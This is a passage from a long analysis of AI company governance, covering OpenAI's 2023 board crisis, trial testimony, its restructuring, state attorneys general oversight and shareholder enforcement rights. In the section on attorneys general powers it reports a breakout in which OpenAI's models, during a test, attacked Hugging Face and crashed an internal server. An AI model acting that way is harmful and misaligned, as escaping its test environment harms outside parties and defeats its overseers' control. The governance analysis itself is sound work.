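| Ilya Sutskever, director and chief scientist | Equity | Daily contact with researchers and executives | One vote |
| Sam Altman, director and chief executive | No direct stake | Almost everything except the plan to dismiss him | One vote, and daily management |
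| Greg Brockman, chair and president | Equity | Much the same as Altman | One vote |
| Microsoft | 49% of the for-profit company, with capped profits | Technical and commercial details, but nothing about the plan | No vote, but it supplied OpenAI's computing |
| Other investors, such as Thrive Capital | Capped claims on profits | Nothing about the plan | No vote |
| About 770 employees | Profit units, with a sale pending | Their own work, but not the directors' complaints | No vote, but they could resign |

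The directors needed four votes to dismiss Altman, so they couldn't have done it without Sutskever. He was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI or owned part of it.

### What directors say Altman hadn't told them

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. According to Robertson and Lopatto's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026), she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, had already answered this complaint in The Economist in 2024, writing that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair reason for not asking the board's permission, but it doesn't explain why nobody emailed the directors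 about the launch.

The directors also say they didn't know Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI has said the arrangement was meant to be temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. The company transferred control to someone else in 2024.

One complaint about safety reviews was that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the joint Deployment Safety Board approved it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the model itself posed no great risk, but she thought the company should follow its own rules while the stakes were low, so that people would trust them later.

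A second complaint involved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. But Sutskever, who had included the story in his memo, admitted that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the review. The sworn evidence that Altman misled a colleague about a safety rule is therefore stronger than the sworn evidence that he released an unreviewed model.

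Directors also distrusted what Altman told them about each other. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Sutskever thought that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

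In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said these incidents mattered because OpenAI's structure depended on managers keeping a board of outsiders informed. She had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Altman disputes this account. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that the problem was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, not lying. He said he hadn't been trying to deceive the board, and Quartz (2026) reports that he called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the directors gave little justification.

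### A 52-page memo

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left the board during 2023. He then took his concerns to the outside directors, who asked him for screenshots.

He opened his 52-page memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

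Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever believed what she told him and didn't check it with the other people involved, even when he named them as witnesses. In one passage of his memo, he claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he previously ran. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, whom Sutskever never asked. "It didn't occur to me," he said of several such omissions. He didn't know whether the board had spoken to the people he recommended in the memo, and he recalled no discussion about it.

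Much of Murati's own complaint is better supported than this method might suggest. She testified in 2026 that Altman had undermined her, set executives against each other and not always been honest with her. She may have misjudged his motives, but she wasn't passing on gossip. She called her concerns "completely management related", so her testimony is stronger evidence about Altman's candour than about any danger from the models.

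### From the dismissal to the settlement

At noon on Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him and removing him from the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and made Murati interim chief executive.

Microsoft learned of the decision a few minutes before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he heard about it when someone pulled him out of a meeting, according to The Wealth Advisor. He asked for a full explanation but never got one.

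OpenAI's executives soon confronted the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die couldn't be their duty. Toner, one of the directors, replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Press accounts had reported this exchange, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner was the speaker and that she had put it even more directly. Her reasoning is defensible, since the mission was to benefit humanity and not to preserve one company, but saying this to executives whose help she needed was a serious mistake.

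On Saturday, Microsoft, Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both. Sutskever recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei were on a call about the merger. He said he was "very unhappy" with the idea but the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

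On Sunday the directors replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a subsidiary to employ them within 24 hours, according to The American Bazaar's report of Nadella's testimony. Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google, Courthouse News reports.

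On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The trial exhibits show that executives helped to time and use this letter. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman asked whether it was time to send the letter. Early on Monday, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign". The revolt was therefore not purely spontaneous, though this does not mean the signatures were insincere.

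The two sides announced a settlement on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave. Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at that point, and the new board promised an independent investigation. Altman testified that he had insisted on a new board. Musk's lawyer pressed him about vetting its members with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider.

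### Why a legal majority wasn't enough

After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors were still a majority of the four-person board. No investor could vote them out, and no court had ordered them to reverse their decision. The settlement required their consent, so they could ask for an investigation, a seat for D'Angelo, and for Altman to stay off the board for a while. Formal control gave them bargaining power, but they couldn't use it to make anyone keep working for OpenAI.

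California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's staff could have started at Microsoft within days. Workers who threaten to quit usually risk losing their income, their colleagues and the tools they need. Microsoft could offer all of these, because it ran the data centres that OpenAI depended on and had a licence to much of its technology. Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Weiss describes this kind of informal leverage, which Microsoft used within a weekend.

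Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the directors put OpenAI's value to the mission at 100 under a chief executive they trusted, 60 under Altman, and 0 if the staff left. If the probability of a mass departure is q, refusing to reinstate Altman is worth 100 × (1 − q), which is more than 60 only if q is below 40%. A letter signed by 700 employees, each with a job offer elsewhere, would persuade most people that q was above 40%.

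Toner's remark can be added to the same calculation. If a ruined OpenAI were still worth 30 to the mission, perhaps because a less careful company would have disappeared, the directors should stand firm as long as q is below 57%. But if the staff all moved to Microsoft, they would continue the company's work under Altman with no nonprofit above him. The directors might well have ranked that outcome below his return to OpenAI. The numbers are invented, but they show why Microsoft's offer was so damaging. It made a departure more likely and meant that one wouldn't stop the research the directors were worried about.

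### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the underlying evidence.

According to that summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. The old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct didn't require them to remove him. They hadn't expected to destabilise the company. They had acted quickly, without warning the people most affected, without making a full inquiry, and without letting Altman respond. The new board declared its confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman became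 a director again.

The criticism of the process is convincing, partly because Sutskever agrees with it. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The finding about safety and the trial testimony, in which directors complained about missed reviews, can both be true, though they are harder to reconcile. No witness has described a particular model that the directors thought too dangerous to release. McCauley worried that the directors couldn't oversee safety at all if they couldn't believe the chief executive. A lawyer classifying motives would call that a loss of trust, but a board that gets nearly all its facts from managers should also count it as a safety problem.

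The review wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI paid for it and the directors who received it got their seats through the settlement. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

### Why the staff sided with Altman

The employee share sale pending that week is the most obvious explanation. An earlier sale had valued OpenAI at about $29 billion, and the new one eventually valued it at $80 billion. Ignoring dilution, an employee whose units were worth $1 million at the old price could expect about $2.8 million. Thrive was leading the purchase and wanted Altman back, so staff had good reason to fear that the sale would collapse without him.

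Money is a better explanation for employees' wish to have Altman back than for their threat to leave. If everyone had gone to Microsoft, their OpenAI units would have become almost worthless. Microsoft's public promise to match their pay reduced this potential loss, but an employee who cared only about the sale would have hoped never to carry out the threat. Many employees may have been bluffing, and the directors had no safe way to find out.

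We also can't tell from the signatures how much the sale influenced staff. All but about 70 people signed (91% of staff), and nobody has published how much equity the signers and non-signers held. Even if the non-signers held less, they might also have been newer, less attached to Altman, or asleep when the letter circulated.

Loyalty to Altman and to colleagues certainly contributed to the staff's opposition to his firing. Hundreds of employees posted that OpenAI was nothing without its people. Sutskever badly misjudged how the staff would react. He testified that he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way", though a newspaper had reported that he expected them to cheer.

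However, some people signed despite distrusting Altman. Murati, who had supplied much of the case against him, later said she acted because OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of her remarks at a Bloomberg conference. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to SarkariForms. The count of 700 signatures doesn't show how many others signed for the same reason.

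Poor communication made all of these motives stronger. By the early hours of Monday the directors had gone through their reasons with Murati, as she told Altman by text, but they hadn't given them to the staff. Their best witnesses still worked at OpenAI, and Murati wouldn't tell her team that her own complaints had influenced the decision. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the dismissal before she would serve as interim chief executive. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which way things would go and didn't realize that her own support would have legitimized the decision.

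The memo's weak evidence explains less of the employees' opposition than people sometimes suggest. They never saw the memo, so they can't have rejected it for relying on hearsay. The weak evidence may have mattered indirectly, if the directors kept quiet because they doubted their examples would survive public scrutiny. More checking would have given them firm evidence to publish.

A mixture of these causes best fits the testimony. The sale and personal loyalty gave most employees a reason to want Altman back, Microsoft made it easy to threaten to leave, and the directors gave staff almost no reason to support his removal. It is unclear whether a full explanation on Friday would have changed the result. It might have won over a few dozen safety researchers and left the other 700 people just as angry.

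### What happened to safety afterwards

In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that year, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Campbell said about half of that team left instead of taking other jobs at OpenAI. She also thought the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

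Fried and Reiter count Sutskever and Murati among the safety-minded people whom the failed dismissal may have driven out. Neither is a clear example. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He had less reason to be tactful than most people who resign, because he had already accused Altman of lying. Murati stayed for ten months after the failed dismissal.

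Other changes strengthened oversight. After the WilmerHale review, the new board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. In May 2024 it created the Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter became its chair and OpenAI confirmed that the committee could delay a release. The 2023 directors controlled the whole company, so in theory they could also have blocked a model, but they had no committee whose regular job was to look for reasons to do so.

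Judging the effect of the dismissal requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, so comparing the lost teams with the new committee is not enough. If the directors had never acted, OpenAI might still have closed its long-term safety teams, since ChatGPT's success had been turning it into a product company for a year, and it might never have created the committee. If the directors had held out, the staff might have stayed under Shear, moved to Microsoft, or ended up working for Anthropic's leaders. Depending on which of these would have happened, the week's events could have been a disaster for safety or could have narrowly prevented something worse.

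Every later director of OpenAI knows what happened to this board, and so does Altman. A threat to dismiss him is therefore probably less believable now than it was on 16 November 2023, even though the Foundation has the same formal right.

### Rehearsing the decision

A board can practise a dismissal before it needs one, using an invented scandal and an outsider who plays the computing supplier. The directors should work through these steps:

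1. **Write the announcement first.** It should contain at least two facts that employees can check, and lawyers should approve it before the vote. Directors who can't publish a single fact probably aren't ready.
2. **Talk to the witnesses.** If secrecy makes this impossible, the board could suspend the chief executive on full pay for two weeks while an outside lawyer interviews people and hears his side.
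3. **Secure the successor.** She should agree in writing to serve, and to tell staff about any part she played. A second candidate should be able to start the same day.
4. **Count the votes again without the least certain director.** At OpenAI, dismissing Altman took four of the six votes, and the directors had exactly four.
5. **List the 20 people whose departure would stop the company's work.** Decide which director will phone each of them in the first hour, and what the director may say.
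6. **Read the computing contract.** Find out whether the supplier could withdraw its chips, hire the staff, or carry on with the company's models. The time to negotiate limits on this, as far as competition law allows, is before a crisis.
7. **Check for pending share sales and funding rounds.** Ask the buyers, as soon as secrecy allows, whether they will go ahead under a new chief executive, and tell staff the answer.
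8. **Agree when to back down.** The directors should decide how many departures they could accept, and what they would demand in return for reversing the decision.
9. **Let the supplier offer everyone a job on the second night.** Measure how long the directors take to respond, and whether the staff have heard a reason by then. If the board loses the exercise, it should find a smaller step that it can enforce, such as halting one model.

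## Enforcing rights and preventing their removal

A court can help when a company ignores a right or rewrites the document that contains it, but only if someone is entitled to sue. A court couldn't have helped OpenAI's directors in November 2023, because they lost without anyone breaking a rule. The table shows who can sue over the main rights in a Delaware company.

| Right | Who can sue | Stake needed | What a court can order |
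|---|---|---|---|
| To inspect records | A shareholder with a proper purpose | One share | The company hands over the records |
| A clause in an investor agreement | The investor who signed it | Whatever the agreement says | Compliance or damages |
| To have directors oversee major risks | A shareholder, on the company's behalf | One share, held since before the failure | Directors pay the company |
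| To have a public benefit corporation balance its three interests | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of them if that is less | Usually a changed decision, not damages |
| To have a nonprofit pursue its mission | The state attorney general, the nonprofit's own directors, and sometimes a donor | None | Compliance, removal of directors, or return of assets |

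### Inspecting the records

A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing often starts by asking for records, as Boeing's shareholders did before they sued. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets her demand them, in writing and under oath, for any purpose reasonably related to her interest as a shareholder. If the company refuses, or doesn't answer within five business days, she can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection. To investigate wrongdoing, she needs only a "credible basis" for suspecting it. In a 2020 case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that she needn't show that the suspected wrongdoing would support a lawsuit.

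*KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019) shows how this right can protect other rights. KT4, an investor in the data company Palantir, asked for information under its investor agreement. Palantir and other shareholders then amended the agreement to largely eliminate KT4's rights under it. KT4 still had its right under section 220 and used it to investigate the amendments. The Delaware Supreme Court ordered Palantir to hand over emails as well as formal documents, because Palantir had done much of the relevant business by email.

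In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to get a court order to inspect company records. Section 220 now lists the records a shareholder can normally see, mainly the charter and bylaws, minutes, papers given to directors, recent financial statements, and directors' answers to questions about their independence. The shareholder must describe her purpose and the records she wants with "reasonable particularity". If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, she must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

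Under the new rules, Larkfield's fund could obtain the board papers for Thursday's vote, which include the phrase "testing complete". It probably couldn't obtain the 200 transcripts, because no director received them. An inspection shows what the directors knew, which may be much less than the company knew. Such evidence can still support a lawsuit, as it did at Boeing. But the rules also give managers a reason to keep alarming results out of the board papers.

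The amendments don't cover demands made on or before 17 February 2025, so the courts kept applying the older law to those. In May 2025, for example, the Court of Chancery let an Amazon shareholder investigate possible antitrust violations. Whether shareholders can ever obtain raw safety results will depend on how strictly judges apply the new "compelling need" test.

Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has stricter requirements. A shareholder must have held shares for six months or own 5% of the company before she can inspect its records. Since May 2025, those records have generally excluded emails and text messages, and shareholders of a listed company can't use an inspection to help a lawsuit they are already pursuing against it. Texas also lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they sue on its behalf. Tesla adopted the full 3% within days of being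 allowed to. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion of shares.

### Suing over the balancing duty

Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue directors who neglect their balancing duty, but if the company is unlisted, those suing must together own at least 2% of its shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $20 billion of shares, equal to the holdings of 2,000 employees with $10 million each.

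A stock market listing cuts the threshold for suing to $2 million, one ten-thousandth of what it was before. At $85 a share, that is about 23,500 Anthropic shares. A charity or a worried millionaire could afford them, but would have to buy them before the decision being challenged. Anthropic's listing exposed it to investors who want quick profits, but also made it much cheaper for shareholders to sue to enforce the mission.

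Winning such a lawsuit would be difficult, because informed directors without a conflict of interest need only a rational reason for their decision. Unless the charter says otherwise, unconflicted directors who get the balance wrong don't owe damages. Shareholders can also use the same right to sue directors for giving up too much profit. Weiss adds that startups can have investors promise not to sue, and that investors in Silicon Valley avoid suing founders because it would hurt their own reputations.

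Members of the public can't sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company affects them or because they care about its stated benefit. If an AI model helped somebody attack a hospital, an injured patient might be able to sue for her injury, but she couldn't ask a court to make the directors honour the mission. When OpenAI planned to free its business from nonprofit control, critics therefore had to persuade public officials to act.

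### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that a public benefit corporation would run its business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun a review that October, after news of the plan emerged.

The plan became urgent in March 2025, when SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that could fall to $20 billion if the company hadn't restructured by the end of the year. Up to $20 billion therefore depended on OpenAI's ability to change the nonprofit's powers.

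In April a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. A separate public letter, "Not for Private Gain", asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring. Weiss notes that its signatories included leading AI researchers and three Nobel laureates. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition's account rested on "serious misconceptions".

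On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The attorneys general were probably decisive because, unlike the letter's signatories, they could have gone to court to block the plan. But the public campaign and Elon Musk's lawsuit were also adding pressure, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

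The letter's organisers weren't satisfied. Their Not For Private Gain letter that month explained that the old structure had protected the mission in two ways: the for-profit company's own contract put the mission first, and the nonprofit managed the company. Because the attorneys general supervised the nonprofit, their oversight extended to every decision the company made. The new corporation would have neither protection by default.

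The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The comparison below comes from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | In none | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | It manages the business | That of a minority shareholder | It appoints directors and can block safety decisions and some major changes |
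| Attorneys general can supervise | All the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost nothing the company does | The nonprofit's remaining powers, and 20 agreed terms |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold in 15 years |

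The group calls the result a substantial improvement on the plan but a loss compared with the old structure. In the restructuring, the nonprofit lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The group also worries that the nonprofit's right to extra shares gives it a reason to favour speed over caution.

### What the attorneys general can do

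Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially weakens the Foundation's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.

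OpenAI must also keep California's attorney general informed. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. It must also give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the authority of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and a copy of the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

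These terms do not give the attorneys general a veto. If Bonta opposed a proposed merger, he would have 21 days either to persuade the Foundation to refuse it or to ask a judge to stop it. The memorandum sends disputes to the state court in San Francisco and sets no fines. It lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, and it preserves the attorney general's other powers. These include suing a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose, and courts can remove such directors.

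The attorneys general have much less power over the company itself. Suppose Bonta wanted to act on the breakout in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its tests but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing. Bonta could ask at the next quarterly meeting whether the Foundation's committee knew. To win in court, he would probably have to show that directors had put money before the mission or failed to do their jobs, because an engineer's bad judgement wouldn't be enough.

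Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are all of humanity. But attorneys general are elected by one state and have other concerns. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the introduction mentions jobs and tax revenue. A future attorney general might care more about those than about a safety committee's independence.

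### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission as a donor, suing in federal court in August 2024. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and said he did so on condition that it remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He claimed that OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust, deceived him and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped.

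In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued, because whether his gifts had created a trust was "a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She indicated that she would have been inclined to block the restructuring if the gifts had created a trust (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue as a donor, but the judge disagreed in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). California's Supreme Court had decided in 1964 that the attorney general wasn't the only one who could sue a charity. People with a special interest in it could too, partly because one official can't police every charity. In 2005, a California court let a donor sue UCLA for not appointing a qualified person to a professorship the donor had endowed. Musk had given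 through intermediaries that legally owned the money before OpenAI received it, but the judge held that this didn't end his right to sue. The rulings help donors who attached conditions to their gifts, not the general public.

The judge also found enough evidence for a trial. After Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI in 2017, Altman and Brockman assured him that they supported the nonprofit structure. Brockman wrote privately that if they converted three months later, "then it was a lie".

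Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Nine jurors, whose verdict was only advisory, took about two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge accepted their finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

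The time limit for breach of a charitable trust was three years, so Musk couldn't sue over wrongs that he knew about, or should have known about, before August 2021. For unjust enrichment, the limit was two years, which moved the cutoff to August 2022. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the full extent only in 2023. But OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, and Musk wrote publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

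The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026), so they did not decide whether a trust existed or whether anyone had broken it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested Musk would struggle on appeal because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence.

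A donor can lose the right to sue while a charity changes in small steps, each too minor to seem worth a lawsuit. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, and so is better able to challenge slow changes. A donor can also protect herself with a signed agreement that states her conditions and requires the charity to tell her in writing before it departs from them.

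Musk's suit brought out facts that no shareholder or journalist had obtained. In 2025, Zico Kolter wouldn't say whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had ever halted a release. In the suit, he testified that it had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. This testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes, is the best public evidence that a committee outside management has changed OpenAI's release dates. However, Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, so the committee's power over unwilling executives remains untested.

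### How protections disappear

A right is easy to remove if others can amend the document that grants it without the holder's consent, as KT4 discovered. A company can also leave a strong document in place and give legal force to a weaker one. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. OpenAI risks state penalties if it breaks that framework, but the framework mostly covers models released to outsiders and says that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice. Its older Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally and provides for outside testing, but Not For Private Gain questions whether OpenAI is committed to the parts that the newer framework omits.

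Conversion changes the law that applies to the company. Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has needed only board approval and a simple majority of the votes, rather than two-thirds, to become an ordinary corporation. A company can also move to another state, as SpaceX did. When shareholders challenged Tripadvisor's move to Nevada, whose law is more favorable to directors, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that courts should give the board's decision the usual deference.

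A company could also remove the guardian's rights by merging into an empty subsidiary whose charter omits them. Courts don't treat a merger as a charter amendment, so a class's separate vote on harmful amendments doesn't cover it. The charter can prevent this by extending the vote to changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court enforced a class vote with that wording in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), and the OpenAI Foundation's veto over changes to its special shares is worded similarly.

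New funding can remove a protection openly, as SoftBank's condition might have done, or weaken it through dilution. OpenAI's shareholders can remove a director of the operating company by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation, which holds 26% of the votes, opposes a removal, the other shareholders need 90% of the remaining votes (0.667 / 0.74). If new share sales cut the Foundation's holding to 15%, the others would need only 78%.

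An empty seat weakens an oversight body even if the governing documents stay the same, as happened when Anthropic's trust left its fourth seat unfilled. OpenAI had 12 months to name a second Foundation director from outside the company's board and took almost 11.

A designer can close each of these routes, at some cost in flexibility:

| Route | Clause to add | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The guardian must consent to any change to its rights, and to any new policy that would replace a protected one | Fixing a drafting mistake takes longer, and the guardian can ask for something in return |
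| Conversion | The guardian must consent to a change of state, legal form or public benefit status | The company may be stuck if a state's law turns against it |
| Merger | The guardian's veto covers changes made by merger, and any buyer must take on its rights | Fewer buyers, who will probably pay less |
| New funding | Managers can't sign a deal that depends on weakening a protection unless the guardian has already agreed | Some investors will walk away, perhaps when the company is short of cash |
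| Unfilled seats | The guardian's other directors cast the missing vote, and an outside body fills the seat after 90 days | The guardian has less reason to hurry, and the outside body may choose badly |

Delaware allows the clause on missing votes because a charter can give some directors more votes than others. Under this clause, the trust's three directors at Anthropic would have had four votes against the other directors' three.

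The guardian can also give its rights away. California's memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the special shares that carry its control, although this would probably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice. A second enforcer is useful if the guardian has come to agree with the managers. OpenAI has one because it began as a charity, and Fried and Reiter say this origin is why it couldn't easily discard its guardians. Anthropic didn't begin as a charity, and when its trust was set up, the only parties who could enforce the trust agreement were the company itself and groups of large, long-standing shareholders, according to the Harvard Law School Forum's 2023 account.

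Larkfield could create a second enforcer by signing a contract with a university, promising to keep the protective clauses and letting the university ask a court to block any breach. Larkfield's investors would worry about a hostile outsider suing, so the contract could rule out damages and cover only the listed clauses. It should also start the time limit for suing when the university receives written notice of a change, so that the limit can't expire while Larkfield makes gradual changes the university doesn't know about.
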